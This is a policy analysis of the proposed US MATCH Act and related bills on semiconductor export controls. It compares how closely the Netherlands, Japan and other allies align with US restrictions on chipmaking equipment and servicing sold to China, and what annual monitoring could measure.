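Under the bill, US diplomats would immediately ask each allied supplier country for two controls. The first is a countrywide control on the listed machines, with a policy of refusing licenses or another policy with "the same practical effect". It would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's. The second is a license requirement, also with a policy of refusal, for sending anything covered by the bill to a listed factory or servicing it there. After 90 days, the departments would have to tell Congress which countries had not agreed.

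After 150 days, the departments would have to certify whether each ally had put in place the controls or policies with the same practical effect. If an ally had not, they would also have to certify that diplomacy was exhausted and had failed, and that more delay would materially harm US security.

A waiver would let the departments extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Departments agreed. To use it, the departments would have to certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward its own controls, and describe what they had done in the meantime to prevent stockpiling. With the waiver, the latest date for a verdict would be day 240.

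If an ally failed to meet the bill's requirements, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to listed machines exported from that country, either directly or by restricting how the ally's toolmakers use essential American components. It would also have to require licenses for servicing at the listed factories, refuse those licenses, and prohibit exports to the factories. The bill covers foreign products with any American content, so the usual 25% allowance would not exempt products made by ASML or Tokyo Electron.

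The Commerce Department could lift or change these controls once the ally had adopted its own with the same practical effect. If the department found that the ally had later materially weakened its controls, it would have 60 days to restore the American ones.

### What "the same practical effect" leaves open

This test depends on the phrase "the same practical effect", which the bill does not define. Its advantage over requiring identical laws is that countries can meet it in different ways. The Netherlands has no Entity List, for example, but it could achieve the same result by refusing every application to send a restricted machine to SMIC. This only works for goods that need a Dutch license. A spare part that is not on the Dutch control list could still go to SMIC, because the exporter would not have to apply for one.

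The bill also does not specify how close the effect of an ally's rules has to be to that of American rules. Suppose American rules would stop 40 machines a year from reaching China and an ally's rules stop 34. The text would allow an official who wanted to avoid a dispute to call 85% the same practical effect, and would also allow one who wanted to put pressure on the ally to disagree because six machines got through. The evidence for those numbers would come mostly from the ally's license files, which the bill gives the United States no right to see.

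The bill is also inconsistent about servicing. The diplomatic request and the clause on withdrawing the American controls cover servicing of any controlled item at the listed factories, but the certification at 150 days covers only servicing of machines under a countrywide control. An ally could therefore pass at 150 days while its engineers kept repairing other controlled equipment at SMIC. If another ally with identical rules failed the certification for a different reason and then fixed that problem, it would still not qualify to have the American controls lifted.

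The bill also does not specify what happens if the departments certify nothing. American controls extend only to countries that the departments have certified as failing, so an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government could miss the deadline. It would be breaking the law, but no controls would follow automatically.

### How the House committee's version differs

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered a different text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered by Representative Michael Baumgartner. It keeps the sequence of list, diplomacy, verdict and extension but gives allies more time and leeway.

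| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| List of machines and factories | By day 60 | By day 90 |
| List of US controls that allies lack | No separate list | Required |
| Verdict on allies | By day 150, for each country | By day 240, for all countries together |
| Waiver | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days |
| Policy on license applications | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
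| Factories of Huawei and Hua Hong | All covered by name | Covered if they make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The most useful addition for measuring alignment is a review of American controls on the listed machines and factories that allies "do not similarly control". Unlike a pass-or-fail test, the review would show where each gap is. Companies could contribute information in confidence, and toolmakers know best which sales their foreign competitors can still make. Toolmakers also have an interest in exaggerating the gaps, so the departments would have to check their claims.

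The House text uses three standards for alignment without defining them. "Similarly control" compares rules, while "the same practical effect", which the text also uses for its verdict, compares results. South Korea's law on industrial secrets might count toward the same practical effect and still leave the country on the list of gaps, because the law is not an export control. For the waiver, the text requires steps toward controls that are "fully-aligned with, or more stringent than" the American ones. The review also covers only gaps in allies' controls, so it would not record a case where an ally was stricter than the United States.

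The House text adds a commercial test, under which officials could not use the waiver in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries. Judging alignment by security and by commercial fairness can give different results. If an ally blocks 95 of every 100 sales that the American rules would block, China loses almost as much as it would under full alignment, but an American toolmaker can still complain that the other five sales went to its direct competitor.

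The House text is firmer about what happens when an ally falls short. The Commerce Department has to extend American controls unless the departments certify that every ally has complied, so an administration can no longer avoid the duty by doing nothing. But two of the three extensions apply only to allies that the departments have listed as falling short, and an administration could still delay those by not producing the list.

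The House text is also better on licensing and enforcement. Before lifting American controls, the departments would have to give Congress their evidence that the ally had complied and explain how they would keep monitoring it. Weak licensing practice, such as approving every application, would count as weakening a control even if the written rule stayed the same.

Baumgartner filed a similar text in the U.S. House in June as an amendment to the defense bill. It requires the departments to consult allies when drawing up the list. It also lets the departments submit the certification and yearly reports to Congress in confidence, which would bar the committees from making them public. Allies may share more about their licensing if they know it will stay private. But outside researchers could not check the evidence behind a verdict, and a government could approve an ally for diplomatic reasons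 without publicly explaining why.

### Measuring cooperation against shared objectives

The STRIDE Act, the other bill on coordination with allies, provides for a yearly assessment of cooperation against objectives that the United States and its partners have agreed on, whereas the MATCH Act measures an ally against a standard that Washington sets.

An ally could do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the United States and the Netherlands agree to restrict five models of lithography machine and to share information about suspicious buyers, and the Dutch government does both. It would meet every shared objective, but it could still fail the MATCH Act's test if it let ASML's engineers service machines at SMIC, even though it had never promised to stop them.

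Shared objectives are the fairer test of whether a partner keeps its commitments. They also suit governments like the Dutch, which avoid naming China as the target of their controls. But the partners can agree on little and then report full success. A yearly assessment would be more informative if it also listed what the United States had requested but not obtained, roughly as the House committee's list of gaps would.

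### A comparison for DUV immersion lithography

DUV immersion machines are a good case for comparing the rules because both suppliers, ASML and Nikon, are in allied countries. The entries on allied law come mainly from CSIS and describe the rules as of early 2025.

| Part | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can control foreign machines that contain American technology | Can control exports from its own territory, under Article 9 of the EU regulation | Can control exports from its own territory, under its 1949 trade law |
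| Items covered | Advanced machines, but Dutch and Japanese exports are exempt from the December 2024 rule | ASML's most capable models since late 2023; most Chinese factories could still buy the NXT:1980i in 2024 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 |
| Destinations | China-wide controls | No China-wide control | No China-wide control |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including SMIC and Huawei | None; would need sanctions law | A list for weapons and certain military uses only |
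| Licensing policy | Generally a presumption of refusal | No announced ban, but Chinese orders for two restricted models fell to zero | No presumption of refusal, according to Reuters in 2023 |
| Servicing | Americans need a license to support advanced chipmaking in China | Controlled only for weapons of mass destruction | Controlled only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Components | Controls aimed at China's production of its own equipment | No such controls | No such controls |
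| Enforcement | Inspections and penalties, with unfinished checks | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |

The rules in the American column mostly have no exports to restrict here, since no US company makes a comparable machine. The practical question is how much the Netherlands and Japan block of what the United States would block if it controlled these exports.

The simplest way to get an overall measure of alignment from the table is to score each part and take a weighted average. In the illustrative scores below, 1 means a full match with the American rule and 0 means no match. The Netherlands gets 1 for licensing because Chinese orders for two of its restricted models stopped, and 0 for named buyers. Japan gets 0.5 for licensing because it has no presumption of refusal, and 0.5 for named buyers because it has only a narrow list. Both get 0.5 for items covered and 0 for servicing.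 The example omits components and enforcement for brevity.

| Weights | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Sales matter most (items 40%, licensing 40%, buyers 10%, servicing 10%) | 60% | 45% |
| Named buyers matter most (20%, 20%, 50%, 10%) | 30% | 45% |
| Servicing matters most (20%, 20%, 10%, 50%) | 30% | 25% |

With the first set of weights, the Netherlands is better aligned than Japan and would pass a 50% threshold. Giving named buyers half the weight halves the Dutch score and puts Japan ahead, even though the laws are the same in all three rows. If servicing gets half the weight, both countries score poorly. The scores themselves can matter as much as the weights. No Chinese chip company was publicly on Japan's list, so a stricter evaluator could give Japan 0 for named buyers, and the Netherlands would then lead in every row.

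A deeper problem with fixed weights is that one control can make another redundant. If a government refuses every Chinese application for a model, a list of named buyers adds nothing for that model, because listed companies such as SMIC already cannot buy it. The list matters for machines and parts that other Chinese companies may still buy. Suppose Chinese factories order 50 NXT:1980i machines in a year, and 15 of the orders come from companies on the Entity List. A Dutch list with the same names would stop at most 15 sales, and fewer if those companies ordered through affiliates. The weight for named buyers should therefore be close to zero for ASML's restricted models but could be large for the NXT:1980i.

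The weight for servicing depends on how many of the machines in China's advanced factories would stop working without their makers' support, which experts dispute. Suppose these factories own 100 immersion machines and want to buy 20 more this year, and an ally blocks the sale of the 20 but allows servicing. The table shows two possibilities for how many of the 100 would stop working without that support.

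| If all foreign servicing ended | Machines lost under full alignment | Machines lost under the ally's rule | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 machines stop within the year | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| Only 5 machines stop | 25 | 20 | 80% |

The same Dutch rule achieves a sixth of the full effect under one assumption and four-fifths under the other. Evidence on how long Chinese factories have kept machines running without the maker's help would help show which assumption is right. Separate figures for engineers and spare parts would also help, but comparing the laws more carefully would not settle the question.

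Counting machines in this way is better than averaging scores, because the evaluator has to state what each gap lets through. It also shows how much measured alignment depends on the American position used as the benchmark. The Senate's MATCH bill would put every DUV immersion machine on the list, including the NXT:1980i. If that became the standard, Dutch controls would look much less aligned without having changed.

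## How closely have allies aligned, and does pressure bring them closer?

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their most advanced chipmaking equipment within a year of the first American rules. They have done much less to restrict older immersion machines, servicing and sales to named buyers. American pressure came before most of the allied steps, but it included persuasion and rewards as well as threats to use US jurisdiction. The timing therefore doesn't show that the threats caused the allies to act.

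| Government | What it controlled | In force | Time since the related US step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment | 23 July 2023 | 9 months |
| Netherlands | ASML's most capable immersion machines and some deposition tools | 1 September 2023 | 11 months |
| Netherlands | Two less capable immersion models | 7 September 2024 | 11 months |
| Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment | 1 April 2025 | 4 months |
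| Taiwan | Exports to Huawei and SMIC | June 2025 | 6 years for Huawei, 4½ for SMIC |

The lags are measured from the US equipment rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and from the dates when BIS added Huawei and SMIC to its Entity List. The four-month lag in 2025 may not mean that allies are aligning faster, because that step covered few goods and was probably easier to take.

### The Netherlands

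The Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's most advanced machines before the United States introduced its 2022 rules. According to *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW, ASML has needed a government license to export EUV machines since 2019, which effectively halted their sale to China.

Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher announced wider controls in a letter to the lower house of parliament on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). The rule covers equipment that is not on the EU's common control list (Staatscourant, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023). Schreinemacher said that publishing it two months before it took effect would give companies time to adapt (Government of the Netherlands, *Government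 publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023), but this also gave Chinese customers time to stockpile.

The Dutch government still approved several exports to China after the license requirement took effect, and revoked some other licenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government minister talks about China's military advantage*. Officials expected only about 20 applications in a year, and it was unclear how many would involve China. With so few applications, a handful of decisions could change the rule's practical effect even if its text stayed the same.

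The 2024 Dutch extension covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which BIS had already restricted. In October 2023, BIS had claimed jurisdiction over exports of those models to advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they contained, unless the exporting country had its own control on them. The Dutch extension therefore moved licensing from Washington to The Hague. Techzine describes it as harmonizing Dutch restrictions with American ones. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) reports that Reinette Klever, the minister at the time, said she had acted for security reasons.

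The Netherlands then took two smaller steps. In December 2024 it began restricting certain goods, software and technology for chips, quantum computing and 3D printing, according to Global Trade Alert. In April 2025 it extended its controls to measuring and inspection equipment. Klever said this extension covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods" (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025).

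Older "dry" lithography machines remain largely open, and Dutch officials can still license an NXT:1980i for a Chinese factory that makes older chips.

### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

Japan's 2023 list is broader than the Dutch one because its toolmakers sell more kinds of machine. Of the 23 items, eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, and the rest for heat treatment and testing. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries, but need an individual license for China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then industry minister, said the measure was not aimed at any one country. Japan later added more items, including electron microscopes for inspecting chips.

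Tokyo Electron's sales to Chinese companies on US lists kept growing despite the rule, though those sales may have been legal in Japan. Japan publishes too little about individual licenses for outsiders to tell how often it refuses them.

South Korea has not adopted a comparable set of controls on chipmaking equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, so a dispute with Beijing could harm more than the country's equipment sales. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that Washington had asked Seoul to restrict equipment and technology for advanced chips. That December, BIS used US jurisdiction to control Korean high-bandwidth memory directly. This closed a gap in the controls on memory sold to China but did not bring South Korea's own law closer to US policy.

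Taiwan pledged support for the US rules soon after October 2022, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. In 2025 it began requiring its companies to get a license before exporting listed high-technology goods to Huawei or SMIC, going further than the Netherlands or Japan in restricting sales to named buyers. The requirement may have changed little for chips, because TSMC already had to obey American rules on both companies. But it lets Taiwanese officials punish violations themselves, which matters because Huawei has already obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo.

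Germany's most important goods are components. Zeiss's optics reach Chinese chipmakers mainly inside ASML machines, so Dutch licensing determines where most of them end up. When a Dutch member of parliament asked whether Germany was taking similar measures, Schreinemacher (2023) replied that the Dutch measure covered only Dutch technologies, though her government wanted national decisions to become part of a European approach. Germany adopted national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technologies in July 2024. In November 2025 the EU added several kinds of chipmaking equipment to its common list. This set a legal minimum for all member states but left licensing to each of them.

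### Machines already in China

Servicing is still the clearest gap between American and allied rules, more than four years after the United States restricted it. According to ChinaTalk, Dutch and Japanese companies are allowed to service even machines they could no longer sell to the same factory.

However, governments may do more than their public rules show. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a critical analysis of the MATCH Act, reports that both governments have taken "often discreet" steps to restrict supplies and servicing for advanced factories, but it gives no details. One possible method is to refuse licenses for spare parts. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's licenses for parts and servicing in China. When asked about this in parliament, ministers replied that controls apply to products, not companies, according to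 Tweede Kamer records. The published answer does not show how many parts still reach SMIC.

Restricting spare parts also requires cooperation between allies. An immersion machine needs a new laser when the old one wears out, and ChinaTalk lists Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton as established suppliers. If the Netherlands restricted ASML's engineers while Japan allowed Gigaphoton to keep delivering, a Chinese factory could still buy a laser from Gigaphoton and hire local engineers to install it. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might eventually replace both suppliers.

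Toolmakers also do not want to lose their servicing business. ChinaTalk says that servicing can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income. The share from ASML's servicing in China alone must be lower, because ASML expects all its business there, including new machines, to make up about 20% of its 2026 sales.

### Why governments held back

In its own documents, the Dutch government puts sovereignty first. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who became trade minister earlier in 2026, told parliament in written answers that May that each country is responsible for its own export control law (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He objected above all to the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders. In June he told reporters in Washington that controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML*). He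 also said that the bill concerned the core of the Dutch economy and its earning capacity.

Revenue is part of the sovereignty argument. In his May answers, Sjoerdsma warned that broad controls could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position, but he gave no estimate. In the 2024–25 session, a member of parliament had asked what would happen to Dutch and European competitiveness if ASML agreed to a request from the US House's China committee. The government declined to estimate this, according to the Tweede Kamer.

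China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue was 33% according to the question that Sjoerdsma answered and 27% according to CSIS. The higher figure may count only machines, not servicing. Either way, ASML now depends less on China. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. A 20% share for China would be roughly €2.3 billion of those sales. ASML could probably sell some of the lost machines elsewhere while demand for AI chips is this strong. Dutch opposition still grew louder in 2026, which suggests that lost sales are not the main reason for it.

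Allies have firmer grounds for fearing retaliation. China announced its controls on gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation if it tightened its controls further, and that Toyota had told Japanese officials it feared losing access to critical minerals. A newspaper reported that the Dutch government had also received a warning, and the government addressed that report in a 2023 letter to the lower house of parliament.

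In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of ordinary chips. CSIS attributes the decision partly to US pressure over a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. China's response disrupted supply chains and contributed to shutdowns at Honda factories in Mexico. A dispute with China can therefore cause this kind of harm even when it doesn't involve lithography or advanced AI chips.

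A Chinese decree adds a legal risk because it lets China retaliate against foreign laws that have effects abroad (Sjoerdsma, 2026). China also plans to list foreign organizations and people who help implement such laws. ASML could face American penalties if it serviced SMIC and Chinese penalties if it stopped. A Dutch control might expose the company less, since ASML would then be obeying its own country's law. If so, the decree gives the Dutch government some reason to act before the United States does.

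Doubts about the security case are more about how broad the controls should be than whether they are needed. Before the first announcement in 2023, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that its ordinary export framework did not suit chip technology, because the same chips go into refrigerators, infrastructure and weapons. In his answers, Sjoerdsma accepts allies' security concerns in general but calls the Dutch approach "surgical". Officials judge each application separately, and the minister stressed that an export control is not an export ban. Schreinemacher (2023) listed the factors they consider as the product, its possible uses, the buyer and the destination. This case-by-case approach conflicts directly with the MATCH Act's policy of refusing whole classes of exports.

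The Netherlands and Japan both issued export control rules under national powers in 2023, which contradicts CSIS's claim that they cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. CSIS argues more persuasively that new controls require slow political and legislative work.

### The dispute of 2026

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that the US has spent long enough trying to persuade allies. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors the bill, says in *H.R. 8170 / S. 4281, Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) that incomplete allied controls let Chinese companies import hundreds of older DUV machines and use them to make advanced chips. It expects Huawei's machines to become obsolete within a few years if servicing ends. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) calls for a firm deadline, after which allies that have not acted themselves would face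 US restrictions.

Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor of the MATCH Act, says the United States and its allies must "move in lockstep to close these gaps" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). FDD Action repeats the industry's argument about fairness to American toolmakers.

European opposition became more coordinated in the autumn. The Dutch foreign ministry told POLITICO that measures that reach beyond US borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell. He also said that the cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed.

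Trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays POLITICO's reporting. The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) confirms that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined the ministers by video. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said afterward that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

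The Dutch parliament then took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperkin* (2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would write too. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

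These governments have been willing to cooperate with Washington on some chip issues. The Netherlands joined a US-led chip pact in June while lobbying against the MATCH Act. Japan and South Korea had already joined, and Taiwan had expressed support, according to the trade publication Bits&Chips.

### Do European controls leak?

Šefčovič defended the EU's controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). If he meant that no restricted machine has reached China illegally, the public evidence neither proves nor disproves it. The European Commission depends on what national authorities detect and report.

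The most serious challenge to the claim of no leakage is a June 2026 Bloomberg report that US officials had told ASML they were concerned that China might have one of its EUV machines. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the minister called Dutch controls robust and said there were no grounds for enforcement action at that time. He would not say whether the United States had shared evidence. Proof that an EUV machine was in China would disprove the claim, but the lack of an enforcement case shows only that Dutch authorities had not found enough to act on.

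Chip knowledge can leak even when export controls stop the machines, and license requirements do little to prevent hacking. A study by the Dutch research institute HCSS found that export controls only partly protect Europe's chip expertise, according to All About Industries' *Export Controls only Partially Protect Europe's Chip Know-How*. ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage* reports an accusation that China has used hacking to steal ASML's technology.

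Most of what American critics object to is legal trade. An NXT:1980i that ASML ships to a Chinese factory with a valid license is not leakage under Dutch law, but anyone who wants to keep all immersion machines out of China would see it as a gap. Šefčovič and Baumgartner could therefore both be right about the same sale. The Vandenberg Coalition overstates the gap when it says Dutch and Japanese companies "do not have the same restrictions" without mentioning the controls they have faced since 2023.

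### Did threats come before allied action?

The Dutch control with the largest effect, on EUV machines, did not depend on US jurisdiction. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied the Dutch government intensively from 2018 to stop a sale to China. They had also looked at blocking the sale themselves, but the machine's American content was below the 25% threshold for US jurisdiction. The Netherlands withheld the license anyway. This is good evidence that pressure can work without a legal threat, although only one Chinese order was at stake and ASML had other buyers for the machine.

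The 2023 controls followed months of talks among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Washington did not publicly threaten to override the Dutch and Japanese governments before they agreed. But both governments knew that Washington had extended its jurisdiction to foreign-made chips for Huawei in 2020 and could do the same to their machines, so an implicit threat may have influenced the talks.

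In 2024 the order of events fits the supporters' case much better. BIS had claimed jurisdiction over two ASML models in October 2023. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials had told allies they might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. Seven weeks later the Dutch government announced its own control on the two models. But this control mostly returned to the Dutch government licensing decisions that the US was already making, so the threat may have had more effect on who issued the licenses than on which machines reached China.

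BIS also offered allies an exemption from its December 2024 rule as a reward. The Netherlands extended its export controls in 2025, after the exemption, perhaps because the Dutch and American governments had agreed on the extension beforehand. But an ally that already had the exemption had less reason to give up anything else, such as servicing.

Controls on newer technologies are the best evidence that allies can agree without threats. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and several other countries restricted quantum computers or advanced transistor technology before the United States issued its matching rule in September 2024. BIS then let exporters ship those items without a license to countries that had equivalent controls. These governments could coordinate partly because few companies had much revenue to lose, so the example is weaker evidence of whether they would give up trade in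 immersion lithography equipment.

The supporters' argument is strongest on servicing, where years of requests have not produced a public Dutch or Japanese ban. Even there, the lack of recent progress is weaker evidence against diplomacy than it looks. CSIS reports that BIS has cut back staff-level contact with foreign governments, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost experienced negotiators. Washington also introduced few new controls for allies to match after December 2024.

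The pending MATCH Act has served as a threat since April 2026. By early December, the Dutch government had protested against the bill but had not announced any control on servicing. It may be waiting to see whether the bill passes before offering a concession, so this is not yet a fair test of whether a deadline works.

ChinaTalk recalls a failed attempt at coercion in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to provoke such a response, because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years and the bill threatens allies' commercial interests more than their security. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that European governments have legal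 means of resisting foreign laws, but he would not say whether they might use them. Open defiance would be much harder for ASML than it was for the pipeline companies, because ASML needs American parts.

### Designing out American parts

If American parts bring a machine under US jurisdiction, its maker has a reason to replace them. How strong that reason is depends on how much American content the rules allow. Suppose a machine sells for $60 million and contains $18 million of American parts, or 30% of its value. Under the usual 25% rule, the company could escape control by replacing $3 million of them. The MATCH Act would allow no American content, so the company would have to replace all $18 million.

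Supporters of wide jurisdiction can argue that a strict rule discourages partial redesigns. If its country lost the exemption, a company that had removed every visible American component could still fall under the December 2024 rule because of a cheap controller chip. ASML also makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, and no other supplier has a replacement ready.

The risk is greater over a longer period and for simpler equipment. Gigaphoton already offers a Japanese alternative to Cymer's lasers for DUV machines. In the satellite industry, strict American controls from 1999 led the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space to sell satellites advertised as free of controlled US parts, and China launched some of these satellites. The company ended the line after an American supplier admitted that it had wrongly sold controlled components for some of the satellites. The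 case shows that foreign manufacturers will try to design out American parts but can find it hard to remove them all.

There is little public evidence of a similar redesign at ASML or Tokyo Electron. Chinese companies' efforts are better documented, including YMTC's project to remove American technology from its supply chain. Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. CSIS estimates that China's domestic lithography production meets only about 1% of its needs, so Dassen's warning is more about future competition than about replacements Chinese factories could buy now.

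## What can annual monitoring establish, and what can it not?

Annual monitoring can show which machines and chips the law covers and how that coverage changes. It provides much weaker evidence of what the controls achieve, because chip factories take longer than a year to build and most estimates of China's output and imports are so rough that they reveal only large changes.

Congress may soon require annual monitoring through the MATCH Act, which is part of the negotiated defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published on 8 December. A vote was still pending on 9 December, when the Dutch trade minister was leaving for Washington to lobby against the act, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

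### What officials would have to report each year

Under the U.S. Senate version of the MATCH Act, from April 2026, the Commerce and State Departments would renew their list of chipmaking equipment and Chinese factories every year. Within 180 days, and then yearly, they would send Congress a report with the list, the factories' owners, the U.S. and allied controls on each machine, and the past year's diplomacy. They would also certify in the report that the listed exports need a license. The bill provides for a formal verdict on each ally only once, at the start. The public would learn from a Federal Register notice that Congress had received the list, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the list itself.

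H.R. 5287 would assign annual monitoring to the Defense Department. *Annual report on advanced semiconductor manufacturing capabilities of China*, a summary of the proposal, describes a report due on 1 May 2026 and every year for five years after that, with a public version online. It would cover China's progress in design, materials, equipment and packaging, its partnerships with other countries, and the ways companies get around controls. The department would also assess whether US and allied controls "remain effective" in curbing China's ability to make chipmaking equipment. The word "remain" implies that the controls were effective to begin with. The test is also narrow, since controls could fail to slow Chinese toolmakers and still keep advanced chips scarce in China for years.

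In April 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a discussion draft of the SCALE Act, which concerns AI chips (U.S. House of Representatives, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, 2026). The draft would give the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence 180 days to publish measures of China's AI hardware, such as processing power and memory speed. They would then estimate how much hardware China has, how much of it is imported, how much Chinese companies own abroad, and how much they can rent. The Commerce Department would use the results to set a yearly limit on chip sales to China.

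The three reports cover different steps between a rule and its result.

| Step | MATCH Act | H.R. 5287 | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Yes, machine by machine | Partly | No |
| Compliance | No | Workarounds and loopholes | No |
| Flow of goods | No | Only as part of circumvention | Yes, including rented computing |
| Chinese capability | Only to decide which machines to list | Yes, for the whole industry | Yes, for AI chips |
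| Military or strategic effect | No | Implications for US security | No |

H.R. 5287 comes closest to addressing what the controls have achieved, but it doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened without them. Neither does H.R. 8287, the bill for a one-time evaluation.

### What the MATCH Act's certification attests

Each annual MATCH report would certify that exports of listed equipment to China, exports of almost anything to the listed factories, and servicing there all require a US or allied license "with a policy of denying such license." This would establish what the law covers, but not how many licenses governments refused, how many machines companies delivered, or what effect withholding machines had.

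The version Representative Baumgartner filed in the U.S. House in June is looser because it requires only a presumption of denial. If officials approved 15 of 60 applications as justified exceptions, they could sign the same certification as in a year when they approved none.

The certification also does not measure alignment, since a license requirement from either government is enough. If the US government took over the licensing of ASML's exports because the Dutch government refused to act, officials could certify full coverage in a year when the two governments disagreed more than ever.

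Officials might never be able to sign the certification if it is taken literally. Both versions exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's, from the countrywide controls. But the certification covers every export of listed equipment to China, including exports to those factories. The Senate version also covers any item containing a chip made with American technology, so a Japanese office printer bound for SMIC would need a license that officials would refuse.

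The timing is also a problem. The House text requires the first certification by day 180, but the controls that would make it true are not due until day 240. In the Senate text, the controls come first, at day 150, unless officials use the waiver, which can give an ally until day 240.

Neither version lets officials certify that coverage is nearly complete. An official who found one small gap would probably sign anyway and mention the gap elsewhere in the report, which would make the certification less informative. If the report also included the numbers of applications, refusals, approvals and deliveries, it would cover compliance and the flow of goods. BIS and its allied counterparts already hold most of those figures.

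### Whether the equipment list can follow China's progress

An annually updated list should show which machines China has learned to make, but the Senate text may not allow that. It lists a machine unless China or another country of concern already makes a comparable one in volumes that meet 75% of "current demand" from those countries. But it applies this test "as of the date of the enactment". Officials reviewing the list in 2030 might therefore have to ask what China could make in 2026.

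In the text, "current demand" could mean demand in 2026 or in the year of the review. In the invented example below, both Chinese tools are as good as the market leader's by 2030.

| | Deposition tool | Etching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output and demand in 2026 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100, already comparable |
| Chinese output and demand in 2030 | 150 of 160 | 90 of 200 |
| Output and demand both fixed at 2026 | 60%, listed | 80%, not listed |
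| Output fixed at 2026, demand updated | 38%, listed | 40%, listed |
| Both updated | 94%, not listed | 45%, listed |

Only the last reading produces a list that follows Chinese progress. Under the first, the yearly review could correct mistakes about 2026 but could not account for anything Chinese toolmakers did later. Under the second, the list would respond to demand, so a surge in Chinese orders could add a machine even if China's ability to make it had not changed. Under either of these two, a type of machine invented in 2029 would always qualify, because nobody in China made it in 2026.

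Some machines stay on the list regardless of what China makes, including DUV immersion lithography tools and any that already needed a license for export anywhere in China at enactment. The factory list, however, can grow as China builds more advanced plants.

If the equipment test were fixed at one date, toolmakers could not get a machine off the list by exaggerating their Chinese competitors' progress, and officials would not reopen every decision each year. But controls could remain on machines that China already makes in large numbers, and American companies would then lose sales with little effect on China.

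The June House text drops the enactment date and replaces the 75% threshold with "high volume", a term officials would define. Most of its list could therefore change as China progresses, although some equipment categories stay on it as they stood on 1 January 2026. But the vague standard makes the yearly lists harder to compare. If a tool came off the list in the third year, the reason might be that Chinese output had risen, or that officials had lowered their definition of high volume from 75% of demand to 50%. The text requires officials to report their method, which would help readers tell which had happened, but they may keep the report confidential.

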